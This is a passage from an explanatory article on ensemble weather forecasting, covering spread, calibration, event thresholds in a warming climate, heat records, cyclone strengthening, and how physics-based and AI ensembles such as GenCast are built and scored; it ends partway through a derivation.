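# Ensemble spread in forecasts of tropical cyclones and heatwaves under climate change

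## What an ensemble forecast is and what its spread means

An ensemble forecast is a set of weather forecasts, called members, for the same place and period. The members start from slightly different estimates of the atmosphere's present state, or run on slightly different versions of a model, so they drift apart. The weather is fairly predictable when the members stay close together, but a wide spread means that several outcomes are possible. The share of members with a dangerous outcome then gives a first estimate of how likely that outcome is.

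The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body whose ensemble is the usual benchmark for others, began issuing forecasts in 1979 without estimating their uncertainty. It issued its first ensembles in 1992, according to its *Fact sheet* on the method. Its current ensemble, IFS-ENS, solves physical equations on a grid of about 9 km and forecasts up to 15 days ahead. ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble* lists 50 members with perturbed starting states and physics, plus one unperturbed control. AI models that learn from past weather now rival such systems with a small fraction of the computation, and several also produce ensembles.

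### Why one forecast is not enough

On 10 June 2026 the founder of a British weather site compared two forecasts for Sunday 21 June. The American GFS model predicted record June heat, with 36 °C around London, while ECMWF's AI model AIFS predicted temperatures barely reaching 20 °C. *Why one weather forecast is never enough* (Gaze, 2026) uses the pair to argue for ensembles. The example supports the argument well enough, since a reader who saw only one forecast would have prepared for either a heatwave or a cool weekend, depending on which it was.

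The forecasts in an ensemble diverge for two reasons. First, nobody can observe every detail of the atmosphere, so each forecast starts from a slightly wrong state, and these small errors grow because the atmosphere is chaotic, as the Met Office's *What is an ensemble forecast?* explains. Second, the model is an approximation and adds errors as it runs. These two sources of error are related, because ECMWF and other centres estimate the starting state partly by running the model, so the model's errors affect the starting state too.

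Errors in a forecast's starting state are hard to separate from errors in the model, as an experiment on GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, shows. Two researchers used the weather that actually occurred to adjust GraphCast's starting states until its forecasts fitted best, which cut ten-day error by 86% on average over 732 start dates. When they gave the same starting states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the gain peaked at 21%, on day 4. Much of the adjustment had apparently been compensating for GraphCast's own faults. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) corrected the model's weights instead of the starting state and got a similar improvement. A good fit after the event therefore doesn't show which kind of error caused the original forecast error, and an ensemble has to allow for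 both.

The errors grow with lead time, the interval between issuing a forecast and the time it predicts. According to ECMWF's *Forecast Error Growth*, they level off at about the difference between two atmospheric states picked at random, at which point the forecast is no better than a guess. Larger weather systems can be predicted further ahead. Forecasts are currently good to around day 2 for small fronts, day 4 for ordinary low-pressure systems and day 8 for the long planetary waves that set the weather regime over a continent.

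Scientists disagree about whether there is a hard limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that even infinitesimal errors at the smallest scales spread to larger ones fast enough to end useful forecasts of individual days after roughly two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports skilful forecasts of past weather to at least 33 days, but from starting states tuned in hindsight, which real-time forecasters don't have. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that the tiniest perturbations grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two in physics-based models, but that AI weather models lack this butterfly effect. Tuning an AI model to match 33 days of past weather may therefore be easier than predicting the real atmosphere that far ahead.

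Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the gap to training data that leave out fast, small-scale motion. Pangu-Weather has separate networks for different time steps. The network with a 24-hour step stays skilful for 9.3 days, while the one with an hourly step loses its skill after 2.0 days but has error growth much closer to that of a physics model. For larger initial errors, though, AI and physics-based ensembles spread at similar rates. It is still unclear how the missing effect influences the probabilities from AI ensembles, particularly beyond two weeks.

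### Ten forecasts of one afternoon

Suppose an ensemble has ten members, and for a city's maximum temperature five days from now they give 29, 30, 31, 31, 32, 33, 34, 36, 36 and 38 °C. The lead time is five days. The ensemble mean is the plain average, 33 °C. The ensemble spread is the standard deviation of the members around that mean:

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of members, $x_i$ the value in member $i$ and $\bar{x}$ the mean. Here it comes to 2.9 °C.

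Suppose the city opens cooling centres when the temperature goes above 35 °C. That value is the threshold, and the chance of passing it is the exceedance probability. Three of the ten members pass it, so the simplest estimate is 30%, which can't be worked out from the mean of 33 °C alone.

One afternoon's weather cannot prove a 30% forecast of heat right or wrong, but the outcomes of many such forecasts can. The probabilities are calibrated if the event follows in about 30% of similar forecast situations, as Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. Ranges can be tested the same way. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) check whether the observed temperature falls inside a 90% interval 90% of the time. A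 forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency every day is also calibrated, so the aim is the narrowest spread that keeps the probabilities calibrated.

Any such test needs a record of what happened everywhere, including places with no weather station. Researchers mostly use a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining old observations with a forecast model. The standard one is ECMWF's ERA5, which is also the main training data for AI weather models. ERA5 is itself an estimate, and Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) caution in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* that most evaluations, including their own, do not account for its errors.

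Each ensemble member forecasts the weather at every place and hour, and the ten temperatures are the members' values at a single place and time. An ensemble can forecast each place and time well on its own and still get the combinations wrong. *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) documents a generative model of weekly coastal sea level that had skill at individual points but failed to capture how the points vary together. The chance of three hot days in a row, or of one storm hitting two ports, depends on those combinations.

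### Spread and error

Forecasters know the spread when they issue the forecast, but they learn the error only after the day has passed. For an ensemble mean of 33 °C, the error is 4 °C if the city reaches 37 °C and 1 °C if it reaches 32 °C, although the spread is the same in both cases.

In a good ensemble the real weather behaves like one more member, so that no statistical test could pick it out of the line-up. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, set out what follows for the averages over many forecasts:

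$$\text{mean squared error of the ensemble mean}=\frac{n+1}{n}\times\text{mean of } s^2$$

The factor in front is needed because the average of a few members is a slightly noisy estimate of the centre. It is 1.1 for ten members and 1.02 for fifty, so with a large ensemble people drop it and expect spread and error to match. For the ten temperatures above, the typical error over many such forecasts should be about 3.1 °C.

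Even with a perfectly good ensemble, the error of a single forecast can be much smaller or larger than the spread. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 °C, about one forecast in four will be within 1 °C and about one in ten will miss by more than 5 °C. This is why, as *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts* (2020) points out, spread and error would not correlate perfectly from case to case even in an ideal system. Spread indicates the typical size of the error, so an accurate forecast with a large spread is luck and not evidence of a fault in the ensemble.

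Spread should also be compared with its usual value, since some places and lead times always have more spread than others. ECMWF's *ENS Mean and Spread* divides it by the average spread of the last 30 runs for the same place and lead time. In September 2017, forecasts made five and three days ahead of the same date both had a spread of 4 to 7 hPa in surface pressure over northern Britain. That was 1.2 to 1.8 times the recent norm at five days but 2.5 to 5 times the norm at three days, so the members still disagreed about a developing low at a lead time when they would normally agree more closely.

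Real ensembles are often underdispersed, meaning they have too little spread for their error and are therefore overconfident. For land temperatures in 2022, Wessel and colleagues found that the ratio of spread to error in IFS-ENS was 0.65 to 0.7 at short lead times, rising to 0.88 at five days. Part of the shortfall may come from a cold bias, which raises the error without changing the spread. Observations were above every member far more often than below every member, which suggests such a bias. Dirkson and Buehner warn that the ratio cannot distinguish underdispersion from bias, and that an ensemble can be unreliable even when its spread matches its error on average. Judging whether the spread is reliable therefore takes several tests together.

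### Two things called a deterministic forecast

A deterministic forecast gives one value or one future with no probability attached. The term covers two very different products, and confusing them causes much of the disagreement over whether AI can forecast extremes.

The first is a single run of a physics-based model. It starts from one estimate of the present and yields one possible future, with storms at close to full strength but perhaps in the wrong place. For years the best-known example was ECMWF's high-resolution run, HRES. ECMWF retired that name in May 2026, according to its *Forecaster User Guide*, and the run is now the ensemble's control forecast. The change fits ECMWF's advice to treat the control as one member among the rest, with no information about its own uncertainty.

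The other product is the output of an AI model whose training minimises squared error. Take a day with two equally likely outcomes, 30 °C and 40 °C. A model that answers $g$ has an expected squared error of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(30-g)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(40-g)^2=(g-35)^2+25$$

which is smallest at $g=35$. Answering 35 °C costs 25, and answering either of the real possibilities costs 50. Training therefore pushes the model towards a temperature that will not occur. If the danger begins at 38 °C, the forecast of 35 °C never raises the alarm, while the true probability is one half. The rule is general: squared error leads to the mean of the possible futures and absolute error to their median, as *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) sets out. (Absolute error, which Pangu-Weather's training uses, is indifferent in this example between all answers from 30 to 40.)

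Minimizing squared error also blurs storms on a forecast map. A forecast that puts the right storm in the wrong place is penalized twice, once for missing the storm where it occurred and once for predicting it where it didn't, so a faint smear scores better than a sharp but misplaced storm. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the best correlation a model can reach with the truth is 0.6, it minimizes squared error by shrinking its variations to 60% of their natural size. Consistent with this effect, GraphCast's three-and-a-half-day forecast of winter storm Eunice, which struck in February 2022, was too weak and too smooth.

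An ensemble mean can understate a storm's intensity because it averages the members. ECMWF's *Basic ensemble Products* gives an example in which every member contains an intense low with gales, each in a different position, but the mean shows a shallow depression with light winds. Forecasters can still examine the individual members, whereas a single AI forecast of the mean has the same weakness and no members to examine.

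AI weather models can be trained to smooth their forecasts less. Subich and colleagues changed GraphCast's loss function so that it no longer rewarded smoothing, then briefly retrained the model. This sharpened its effective resolution from 1,250 km to 160 km and improved its forecasts of cyclone strength. The model still produces a single forecast, with no probabilities.

Comparing an AI model that aims for the mean with a single physics run can favour either one, depending on how they are scored. Biegert and colleagues argue that average squared error favours the AI model. The physics run has the advantage when forecasts are scored only on days when a record fell, because it does not shrink towards the mean. Wessel and colleagues found that, on record heat, HRES was above the mean of its own ensemble in more than 80% of cases. Neither result is strong evidence of which system's forecasts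 contain more information about the coming weather. Wessel and colleagues are right to insist on comparing ensembles with ensembles, which avoids the problem.

### When the spread should change a decision

If each of the ten temperatures were 12 °C lower, the members would run from 17 to 26 °C with a mean of 21 °C, and the spread would still be 2.9 °C. Few people would change their plans because of that spread. At the original temperatures, the same spread means a 30% chance that the cooling centres will be needed, when the mean alone would suggest only a warm afternoon. The practical question is when knowing the spread should change what people do, and whether it does so more often for cyclones and heatwaves than for ordinary weather.

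Ensemble spread may matter most for cyclones and record heat, where it is hardest to verify. Harm from heat and wind rises steeply past certain levels, which tend to be reached by only the few most extreme members. With a cyclone, a modest shift in the track can decide whether a town gets damaging wind at all. Thresholds matter in ordinary weather too. A farmer watching for frost cares about the coldest members just as a health service cares about the hottest, but the farmer can check the forecast's record over hundreds of nights. Cyclones and record heat offer few past cases. Warming makes this problem worse, particularly for AI ensembles, which learned how much to spread their forecasts from a cooler climate than the one they now have to forecast.

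## Choosing the event and its threshold as the climate warms

Forecasters must define an event before they can count the ensemble members that predict it. A usable definition specifies the quantity, place, period and threshold, such as a maximum temperature above 35 °C at the airport on Tuesday, or a wind of at least 64 knots at the harbour within three days. Most thresholds are based in some way on past weather, which is becoming a poorer guide as the climate warms. St. John (2025) reported that 2025 was among the three hottest years on record and that the three-year global average temperature passed 1.5 °C above preindustrial levels for the first time.

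### Thresholds and ageing reference periods

The simplest threshold is an absolute one, a fixed value in physical units. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) selects 178 cyclones with sustained winds of at least 64 knots, the strength at which a storm counts as a hurricane or typhoon. A 64-knot wind puts the same load on a roof in any climate, so warming changes only how often the event occurs. But a single value suits few places, since an afternoon of 35 °C is ordinary for July in Seville and an emergency in Glasgow.

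Local percentiles avoid this problem by using each place's own climate. A health service might define a hot day as one above the temperature that 1% of days exceeded in 1991–2020, but that percentage holds only for those years. If the mean has since risen by half a standard deviation and nothing else has changed, 3.4% of days now exceed the threshold. Updating the reference years brings the figure back to 1%, but only by raising the threshold, so some afternoons that would once have triggered a warning no longer do. People's bodies and homes may not have adapted by the same amount.

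Percentiles can also hide errors in wind strength that matter to users. Chalumeau and colleagues calculated percentiles from each model's own forecasts to test whether the model put the strongest winds in the right place. This test does not penalize a model whose winds are uniformly too weak. That is sensible for comparing models, but of little use to a port that needs to know whether the wind will reach 64 knots.

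An impact threshold is the level at which harm begins to increase, such as the temperature above which a city sees more deaths. Air conditioning raises it and an ageing population lowers it, so it can go out of date even in a steady climate. It is also hard to estimate, because records of harm are short and mostly come from cooler decades.

A threshold can also be based on past records. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) takes the highest ERA5 temperature at each place in each calendar month of 1979–2021, then raises that limit in steps of the local standard deviation of the monthly maxima. Two degrees beyond the record therefore counts for more in the tropics, where temperatures vary little, than in Siberia. As the climate warms, however, past heat records become easier to break and cold records harder. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared the weather of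 2020 with the records of 1979–2017 and counted around 160,000 new heat records and 33,000 new cold ones, as described in Tandon (2026), *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. A steady climate would have produced similar numbers of each.

An impact threshold in physical units is the right choice for a decision, because harm depends on the temperature or wind speed, not on its rank in an archive. Percentiles and records are better for comparing places and testing forecasts, provided they are quoted with their reference years.

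### What a shift and a widening do to rare events

Take a city whose summer maximum temperatures follow a bell curve with a mean of 23 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C. The 35 °C limit for opening cooling centres is then 3 standard deviations above the mean. The chance of passing a limit $x$ is

$$P=1-\Phi(z),\qquad z=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $\Phi(z)$ the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

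| Climate | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of passing 35 °C | About one day in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 23 °C | 4 °C | 0.13% | 740 |
| Mean higher by 1 standard deviation | 27 °C | 4 °C | 2.3% | 44 |
| Distribution 20% wider | 23 °C | 4.8 °C | 0.62% | 160 |
| Both changes | 27 °C | 4.8 °C | 4.8% | 21 |

Even a 1 °C rise in the mean increases the chance of passing 35 °C from 0.13% to 0.30%. The chance of passing a lower threshold grows by a smaller factor. A 4 °C rise multiplies the chance of passing 35 °C by 17, but it multiplies the chance of passing 27 °C by only three, from 16% to 50%. In 2001 the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, noted that for rainfall, a higher mean alone could turn a 100-year flood into a 25-year one.

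Richard Katz and Barbara Brown argued in 1992 that the more extreme an event is, the more its frequency depends on variability relative to the mean. The reason is visible in the slopes of the formula above:

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial \mu}=\frac{\varphi(z)}{\sigma},\qquad \frac{\partial P}{\partial \sigma}=\frac{z\,\varphi(z)}{\sigma}$$

where $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the bell curve at $z$. The second slope is $z$ times the first. At 3 standard deviations, a tenth of a degree added to the standard deviation therefore does three times as much as a tenth of a degree added to the mean. Closer than 1 standard deviation to the mean, the order reverses.

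The argument compares changes in the mean and standard deviation degree for degree, but warming does not raise the two equally. In the table, the mean rises by 4 °C and the standard deviation by only 0.8 °C, so the mean has a much larger effect. The standard deviation would have to grow from 4 to 6 °C to match it. *Global changes in extreme events attributed to changes in mean climate* (2021), from the Dutch weather institute KNMI, describes a test with large sets of climate simulations. The warmer mean explained most of the increase in monthly heat extremes, while changes in variability mattered a good deal for heavy monthly rainfall.

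That is good evidence against reading Katz and Brown as a forecast for heat, but weaker evidence about single hot days. Monthly averages vary less than daily temperatures, so the same warming spans more standard deviations, and the shift in the mean is bound to matter more than a change in spread. The test also relies on climate models, which do not reproduce some of the strongest observed widening of the temperature distribution, as the evidence on heat below shows.

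Sippel, Zscheischler and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying changes in climate variability and extremes*, identify pitfalls in the common practice of expressing temperatures in standard deviations of a reference period. One is that thirty yearly values give only rough estimates of the mean and standard deviation. Even if the climate doesn't change and temperatures follow a normal distribution, later years will exceed the estimated 3-standard-deviation mark about 0.3% of the time instead of 0.13%. A short reference period can therefore make very rare events appear to double in frequency without any warming.

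### The variability of a climate and the spread of a forecast

The 4 °C in this example is the climate's variability, or how much its summer days differ from one another. Ensemble spread is how much the forecasts in an ensemble differ for one particular day. People call both uncertainty, but a climate can be highly variable and its weather still easy to forecast a few days ahead.

A simple sum connects them. For a large, calibrated ensemble,

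$$\sigma^2=\text{mean of } s^2+\text{variance of the ensemble means}$$

where $s$ is the forecast spread. Suppose that the city's five-day forecasts have a typical spread of 3 °C. The climate variance of 16 then splits into 9 for the spread and 7 for the differences between one forecast's mean and another's. If the climate widens by 20%, the total rises to 23. All of the extra 7 could go into the spread, which would grow to 4 °C and make forecasts clearly less certain. Or all of it could go into the ensemble means, in which case hot and cool days become more different from each other and the forecasts are as sharp as before. The widening of the climate does not settle which.

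News about heat often blurs the distinction between summers that vary more and summers that are harder to forecast. Merten (2025) reports in *Heatwaves in Northern and Central Europe becoming more intense and unpredictable* that a team led by Goratz Beobide-Arsuaga at the University of Hamburg removed the long-term warming trend from around 250 climate simulations and studied the remaining fluctuations. Summer variability increased in central and northern Europe, where soils will alternate more often between wet and dry. Moist soil cools the air by evaporation, but dry soil does not. Variability fell in southern Europe, where soils are already too dry to have much influence. "Unpredictable" in the title means that a mild summer may come before a record one. The team did not test weather forecasts, and some of the added variability may even be predictable, since forecasters can estimate soil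 moisture in advance.

### Whether warming makes the weather harder to forecast

There is less research on forecasts, and its main results conflict. *Midlatitude Error Growth in Atmospheric GCMs* (2021) measured how long small errors took to grow to their maximum in two models. In a simplified dry atmosphere, a stronger temperature contrast between equator and pole made weather systems grow faster and shortened the useful forecast window. In a full model with moisture, errors reached their maximum sooner in warmer climates. Stanford University's *Climate of chaos* (2021) reports that a few degrees of warming shortens the window by about a day.

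Scher and Messori (2020), in *How Global Warming Changes the Difficulty of Synoptic Weather Forecasting*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They combined a climate model with an ensemble forecast model under high emissions and found that day-to-day weather patterns could become significantly easier to predict, especially in the Northern Hemisphere. They attributed this to a weaker temperature contrast between equator and pole. But weekly summer rainfall became harder to predict in most regions.

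In both papers, a weaker contrast slows the growth of errors. They differ on what else happens in a warmer, moister atmosphere and whether it outweighs that effect. Two modelling studies can't settle this, and the answer may vary from place to place. An outside scientist quoted in PreventionWeb's *Climate change could make weather harder to predict* expected that forecasts might become less reliable in some parts of the world and more reliable in others.

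At longer ranges, predictability depends heavily on El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, which is a main basis for seasonal forecasts. US CLIVAR's *Historical and projected changes in climate predictability* reports that, in five large sets of climate simulations, seasonal predictability rose, fell or stayed the same depending on how the strength of each model's El Niño changed. Mayer and Barnes, in work summarised in Eos' *Quantifying changes in midlatitude subseasonal prediction skill*, found a similar dependence three weeks ahead in a single climate model, with the largest changes during events such as El Niño.

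Forecasters therefore have no sound reason to widen or narrow every forecast by a fixed amount to allow for warming. A physics-based ensemble should largely adjust by itself, since its spread comes from its equations. This is less certain for AI ensembles, which were trained in a cooler climate. *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (2024) found that errors in a simulated climate 2.9 °C warmer were comparable with those for 2023, though some models drifted cold. It tested single forecasts, not ensemble spread.

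### Heat records and the regions that outpace the models

The evidence that warming changes the extremes themselves is much firmer. In a steady climate, the chance that year $n$ of a series sets a new record is $1/n$, because each of the $n$ years is equally likely to be the hottest. This holds for a distribution of any shape. A 75-year series has a 1.3% chance of a new record next year, and a century of data should contain only about five records, most of them early on. Fischer, Bador and colleagues (2025), in *Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate*, give an approximation for a bell curve whose mean rises by $\nu$ a year:

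$$P(\text{record})\approx\frac{1}{n}+\frac{\nu}{\sigma}\,\frac{2\sqrt{\pi}}{e^2}\sqrt{\ln\frac{n^2}{8\pi}}$$

If the yearly maximum rises by 0.2 °C a decade and has a standard deviation of 2 °C, the chance of a new record in year 75 is about 2.4%, compared with 1.3% without warming. The $1/n$ term shrinks as the series gets longer, but the warming term does not. The warming term depends on the trend divided by the variability, so for a given trend, records are broken most often where temperatures vary least. This is why records are especially frequent in the tropics and over the oceans.

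Fischer and colleagues compare the observed number of records with the number expected in a steady climate. In 2016–2024, all-time daily heat records on land were about 4.1 times as frequent as expected without warming, and in 2024 they were 6.2 times as frequent. Cold records occurred at 20–50% of the expected rate, depending on the dataset.

Tandon notes that during the 2021 heatwave in the north-western United States and Canada, some places beat their old records by up to 5 °C. Fischer and colleagues call an event record-shattering if it beats the record by a large fixed margin, typically one standard deviation of the yearly maxima. Under very high emissions, week-long heat that beats the record by at least three standard deviations becomes 2 to 7 times as likely in 2021–2050 as in 1981–2010. But they caution against treating a large margin as proof of warming. In a steady climate, margins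 shrink over time if the distribution has an upper limit, but they grow if it has a heavy tail, as daily rainfall often does.

How often heat records are broken depends on how fast the climate is warming, not how warm it is. By 2100, land areas would see 15.7 times as many daily heat records as in a steady climate under high emissions, but only 1.8 times as many under very low emissions, which is fewer than today. In the very low emissions case, a city that issued warnings only for record heat would issue fewer of them, even though its summers stayed as hot as ever. This is another reason to base warnings on impact.

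In *Where is the probability of the next record-shattering extreme highest?* Fischer, Huser and colleagues (2025) argue that places with little recent warming often deserve particular attention, because natural fluctuations may have masked the warming there, leaving the old record low compared with what the present climate can produce.

The hottest days do not always warm at the same rate as the rest of summer. Kornhuber, Bartusek and colleagues (2024), in *Global emergence of regional heatwave hotspots outpaces climate model simulations*, compared two percentiles of each year's daily maximum temperatures over 1958–2022, the 99th for the most extreme days and the 87.5th for an ordinary summer day. The most extreme days warmed faster in north-western Europe, central China, southern South America, the Arabian Peninsula and several other regions, where the gap between the percentiles grew at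 rates near or beyond the upper end of 49 climate simulations. Over land as a whole, the observed area where the gap grew by more than 0.5 °C a decade was four times as large as in the simulations.

The models reproduced moderate trends well, and the tail narrowed over large parts of North America and Siberia, so the result does not show a general failure of the models. An older reanalysis, JRA-55, also shows weaker trends than ERA5 in the hotspots, which makes the size of the gap less certain than its existence. Setting thresholds by shifting an old distribution up by the average warming will therefore understate the risk of extreme heat in north-western Europe and may overstate it in Siberia.

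### Cyclones: stronger storms, uncertain numbers

Chalumeau and colleagues, citing the IPCC, note that intense storms are projected to make up a growing share of all tropical cyclones. The number of intense storms need not increase, however. If their share rises from 20% to 25% while the total number of cyclones falls by a fifth, there are as many intense storms as before.

The speed at which storms strengthen is a more direct worry for forecasters. Emanuel (2017), in *Will Global Warming Make Hurricane Forecasting More Difficult?*, starts from a formula for a storm that meets no obstacles such as wind shear. In its usual form it is

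$$\frac{dV}{dt}\approx\frac{C_k}{2h}\left(V_{pot}^2-V^2\right)$$

where $V$ is the storm's wind speed, $V_{pot}$ the highest speed that the sea and air can support, $C_k$ a measure of how readily heat passes from the sea to the air, and $h$ the depth of the air layer next to the sea. For a storm of 30 m/s with a potential of 60 m/s, this gives about 110 knots of strengthening in a day. Raising the potential by 10%, as warmer water might, makes the storm strengthen 28% faster. Modest gains in peak strength therefore come with much larger gains in speed.

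Emanuel then simulated thousands of storms that hit the United States, using the output of six climate models under high emissions. Strengthening by 60 knots in the last 24 hours before landfall went from about once a century in the late 20th century to once every 5 to 10 years by the end of the 21st. Part of that comes from a 118% increase in the number of landfalling storms, which is high compared with the IPCC's 2013 range of roughly plus or minus 60% for the number of North Atlantic storms. When Emanuel held the Atlantic total constant, rapid strengthening before landfall still became substantially more common, so the increase looks more reliable than the figure of 5 to 10 years.

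Forecasters already struggle with such storms. In October 2015 Hurricane Patricia strengthened by 105 knots in 24 hours, when the US National Hurricane Center had predicted 30. Lin, in *Will Events Like Hurricane Otis Become More Common?*, reports that all the commonly used hurricane models missed the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Otis. The historical record also contains very few of the worst cases. Skeptical Science lists eight storms since 1950 that strengthened by at least 40 mph in the day before landfall. Three of them were in 2017–2020, which is far too few to establish a trend. None of the eight strengthened by 60 knots, though Humberto in 2007 came close with 65 mph, or about 56 knots.

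Rain needs its own threshold, because hurricane categories are based only on wind speed, and a weak, slow storm can cause a disastrous flood. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, which is the main physical reason to expect wetter cyclones. Fischer and colleagues found that one-day rainfall records on land, from all types of weather, have been set more than 40% more often in recent years than they would be in a steady climate. Local rainfall records come in clusters separated by long gaps, so a town can go decades without a new one while the risk rises.

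### When the historical frequency is no longer a safe fallback

When a forecast has little skill, forecasters usually fall back on the historical frequency because, as ECMWF explains, a single forecast at long lead times has larger errors than the climatological average. But the historical frequency can be wrong if the climate has changed since the reference period. In the example city, the chance of 35 °C is 0.13% based on an archive from the old climate, but the true figure may be 2.3%. Such changes can happen quickly. CarbonCopy's *Climate Extremes in 2025 Exposed Inequalities and Limits to Adaptation* (2026) cites a finding by the research group World Weather Attribution that some heatwaves are now up to ten times as likely as in 2015.

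An outdated base rate distorts a forecast more when the forecaster gives it more weight. If an ensemble gives 30% and the forecaster puts 80% of the weight on it and 20% on the base rate, the result is 24% with either the old base rate or the current one. Two weeks ahead, the ensemble might give 5% and deserve only 30% of the weight. The result is then 1.6% with the old base rate and 3.1% with the current one, so someone who acts at 2% would act only if the forecast used the current rate.

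Using only recent years leaves too few extreme days to set a reliable threshold. Ten summers contain about 920 days, so an event with a 0.13% chance on any day should occur about once. The practical remedy is to keep the long archive and add the local warming to the older temperatures, with a larger adjustment where the upper tail of the temperature distribution is lengthening. The result still depends on good estimates of the warming and the tail.

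An ensemble avoids much of this work because it starts from the present atmosphere and, in most systems, the present sea temperatures, so it includes the warming so far without anyone having to estimate it. Its probabilities therefore deserve more weight than they did in a steadier climate, even at lead times where forecasters used to prefer the archive. However, a modest error in the spread can change a small probability severalfold. For an event beyond the record, forecasters have little choice but to use the ensemble, since Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that an archive gives zero probability to anything above its own maximum.

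## Producing the ensemble with physics-based and AI models

The number of ensemble members that forecast temperatures above 35 °C depends on what makes the members differ. In a physics-based ensemble, forecasters design the perturbations. Most AI ensembles learn from past weather how much their members should differ, and what they learn can be inaccurate.

### Perturbing a physics-based model

ECMWF perturbs both the starting state and the physics of IFS-ENS, as Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) explain in *AIFS-CRPS*. Part of each starting perturbation comes from repeating data assimilation, the procedure that blends new observations with a short forecast to estimate the present state. The repeated estimates tend to differ most where observations are sparse. The rest comes from singular vectors, the error patterns that grow fastest early in the forecast. Errors picked at random would mostly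 grow more slowly, leaving the ensemble with too little spread. During each run, the model also randomly varies the effects of processes too small for its grid, such as heating from individual thunderstorms.

Every member is a complete run of the model, so large ensembles need a lot of computing. *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) lists about an hour on 96 processors for one IFS-ENS member on a grid of roughly 0.2°, the spacing ECMWF used until mid-2023. Computing rises with about the cube of the resolution, so the present grid, with half that spacing, should need around eight times as much. This is why physics-based ensembles usually have only 30 to 50 members, according to *Controllable Probabilistic Forecasting with Stochastic Decomposition Layers* (Schreck, Chapman and colleagues, 2025). It is also why some run on a coarser grid than the same centre's best single forecast.

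### Perturbing an AI model built for single forecasts

The simplest AI ensemble runs an existing model from many slightly different starting states. In *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) did this with GraphCast to get a benchmark for their own model. The perturbations that come with ERA5 were not enough, so they added random ones, but the ensemble was still consistently overconfident. It had a better probabilistic score than IFS-ENS on only 27% of the quantities they compared. Much of this is probably because GraphCast was trained towards the mean, which removes differences between members that a real atmosphere would amplify.

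Varying the model as well as the starting state helps. A team at CW3E, a weather research centre at the University of California San Diego, saved copies of a network at 90 points during one training run. Starting each copy from six perturbed states gave 540 members in five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). The team's *Toward Calibrated Ensembles of Neural Weather Model Forecasts* (2025) reports better calibration than other AI systems and results comparable to those of ECMWF's ensemble, though for only four variables.

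### GenCast: sampling by diffusion

GenCast, from Google DeepMind, is designed to produce different ensemble members by using new random noise for each one. It begins each 12-hour step with a global field of noise. A network then refines the field over several passes, using the two preceding weather states as a guide, until it is a plausible change in the weather over the next 12 hours. GenCast adds that change to the current state and takes 30 of these steps to produce a 15-day forecast.

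GenCast is a diffusion model, like many image generators. During training, the network is given past weather with noise added and learns to remove the noise. Similar starting states in the archive led to different weather, and the network learns to produce that variety when it starts from different noise. If 30 °C and 40 °C were equally likely, a perfectly trained GenCast would forecast 30 °C in about half its members and 40 °C in the other half.

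Price and colleagues trained GenCast on ERA5 for 1979–2018 and perturbed its starting states. In forecasts for 2019 it scored significantly better than IFS-ENS on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time, and its individual members kept realistic fine detail. Its drawback is that it is slow. Each step takes several passes through the network, so one 15-day member needs about eight minutes on a TPU, Google's specialised AI chip.

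### Training on the CRPS

Faster models produce each step in one pass, so their training needs a score that rewards a good set of members. Most use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which for $n$ members $x_i$ and an observed value $y$ is

$$\text{CRPS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i-y|-\frac{1}{2n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i-x_j|$$

The first term is the average distance from the members to the truth. The second is half the average distance between two different members. Lower scores are better, and scores have the same unit as the forecast quantity. A single forecast has no second term, so its score is the absolute error. If the city in the earlier example reaches 37 °C, the ten-member ensemble scores 2.4 °C, while a single forecast of 33 °C scores 4 °C.

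In the earlier example, where 30 °C and 40 °C are equally likely, an ensemble that always gives 35 °C is 5 °C from the truth either way. Its members are identical, so there is no distance between them to subtract, and it scores 5. Two members drawn at random from the true distribution agree half the time. They then score 0 if both are right and 10 if both are wrong, which averages 5. The other half of the time, one gives 30 °C and the other 40 °C. Their average distance to the truth is 5 °C and half the distance between them is also 5 °C, so they score 0. The average over all cases is 2.5.

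Exaggerating the spread also worsens the score. Members that gave 20 °C or 50 °C at random would score 7.5 on average, because their extra distance from the truth raises the score more than their extra disagreement lowers it. On average, nothing scores better than members drawn from the true distribution, which makes the CRPS suitable for training.

The factor $n-1$ in the formula looks like a detail, but it matters because developers often train with only two members to save computing. The older form of the score divides by $n^2$ instead, which halves the reward for disagreement when $n$ is 2. Suppose the truth varies around the forecast centre in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the members vary around it with standard deviation $s$. If the score subtracts $c$ times the average distance between two members, the best spread satisfies

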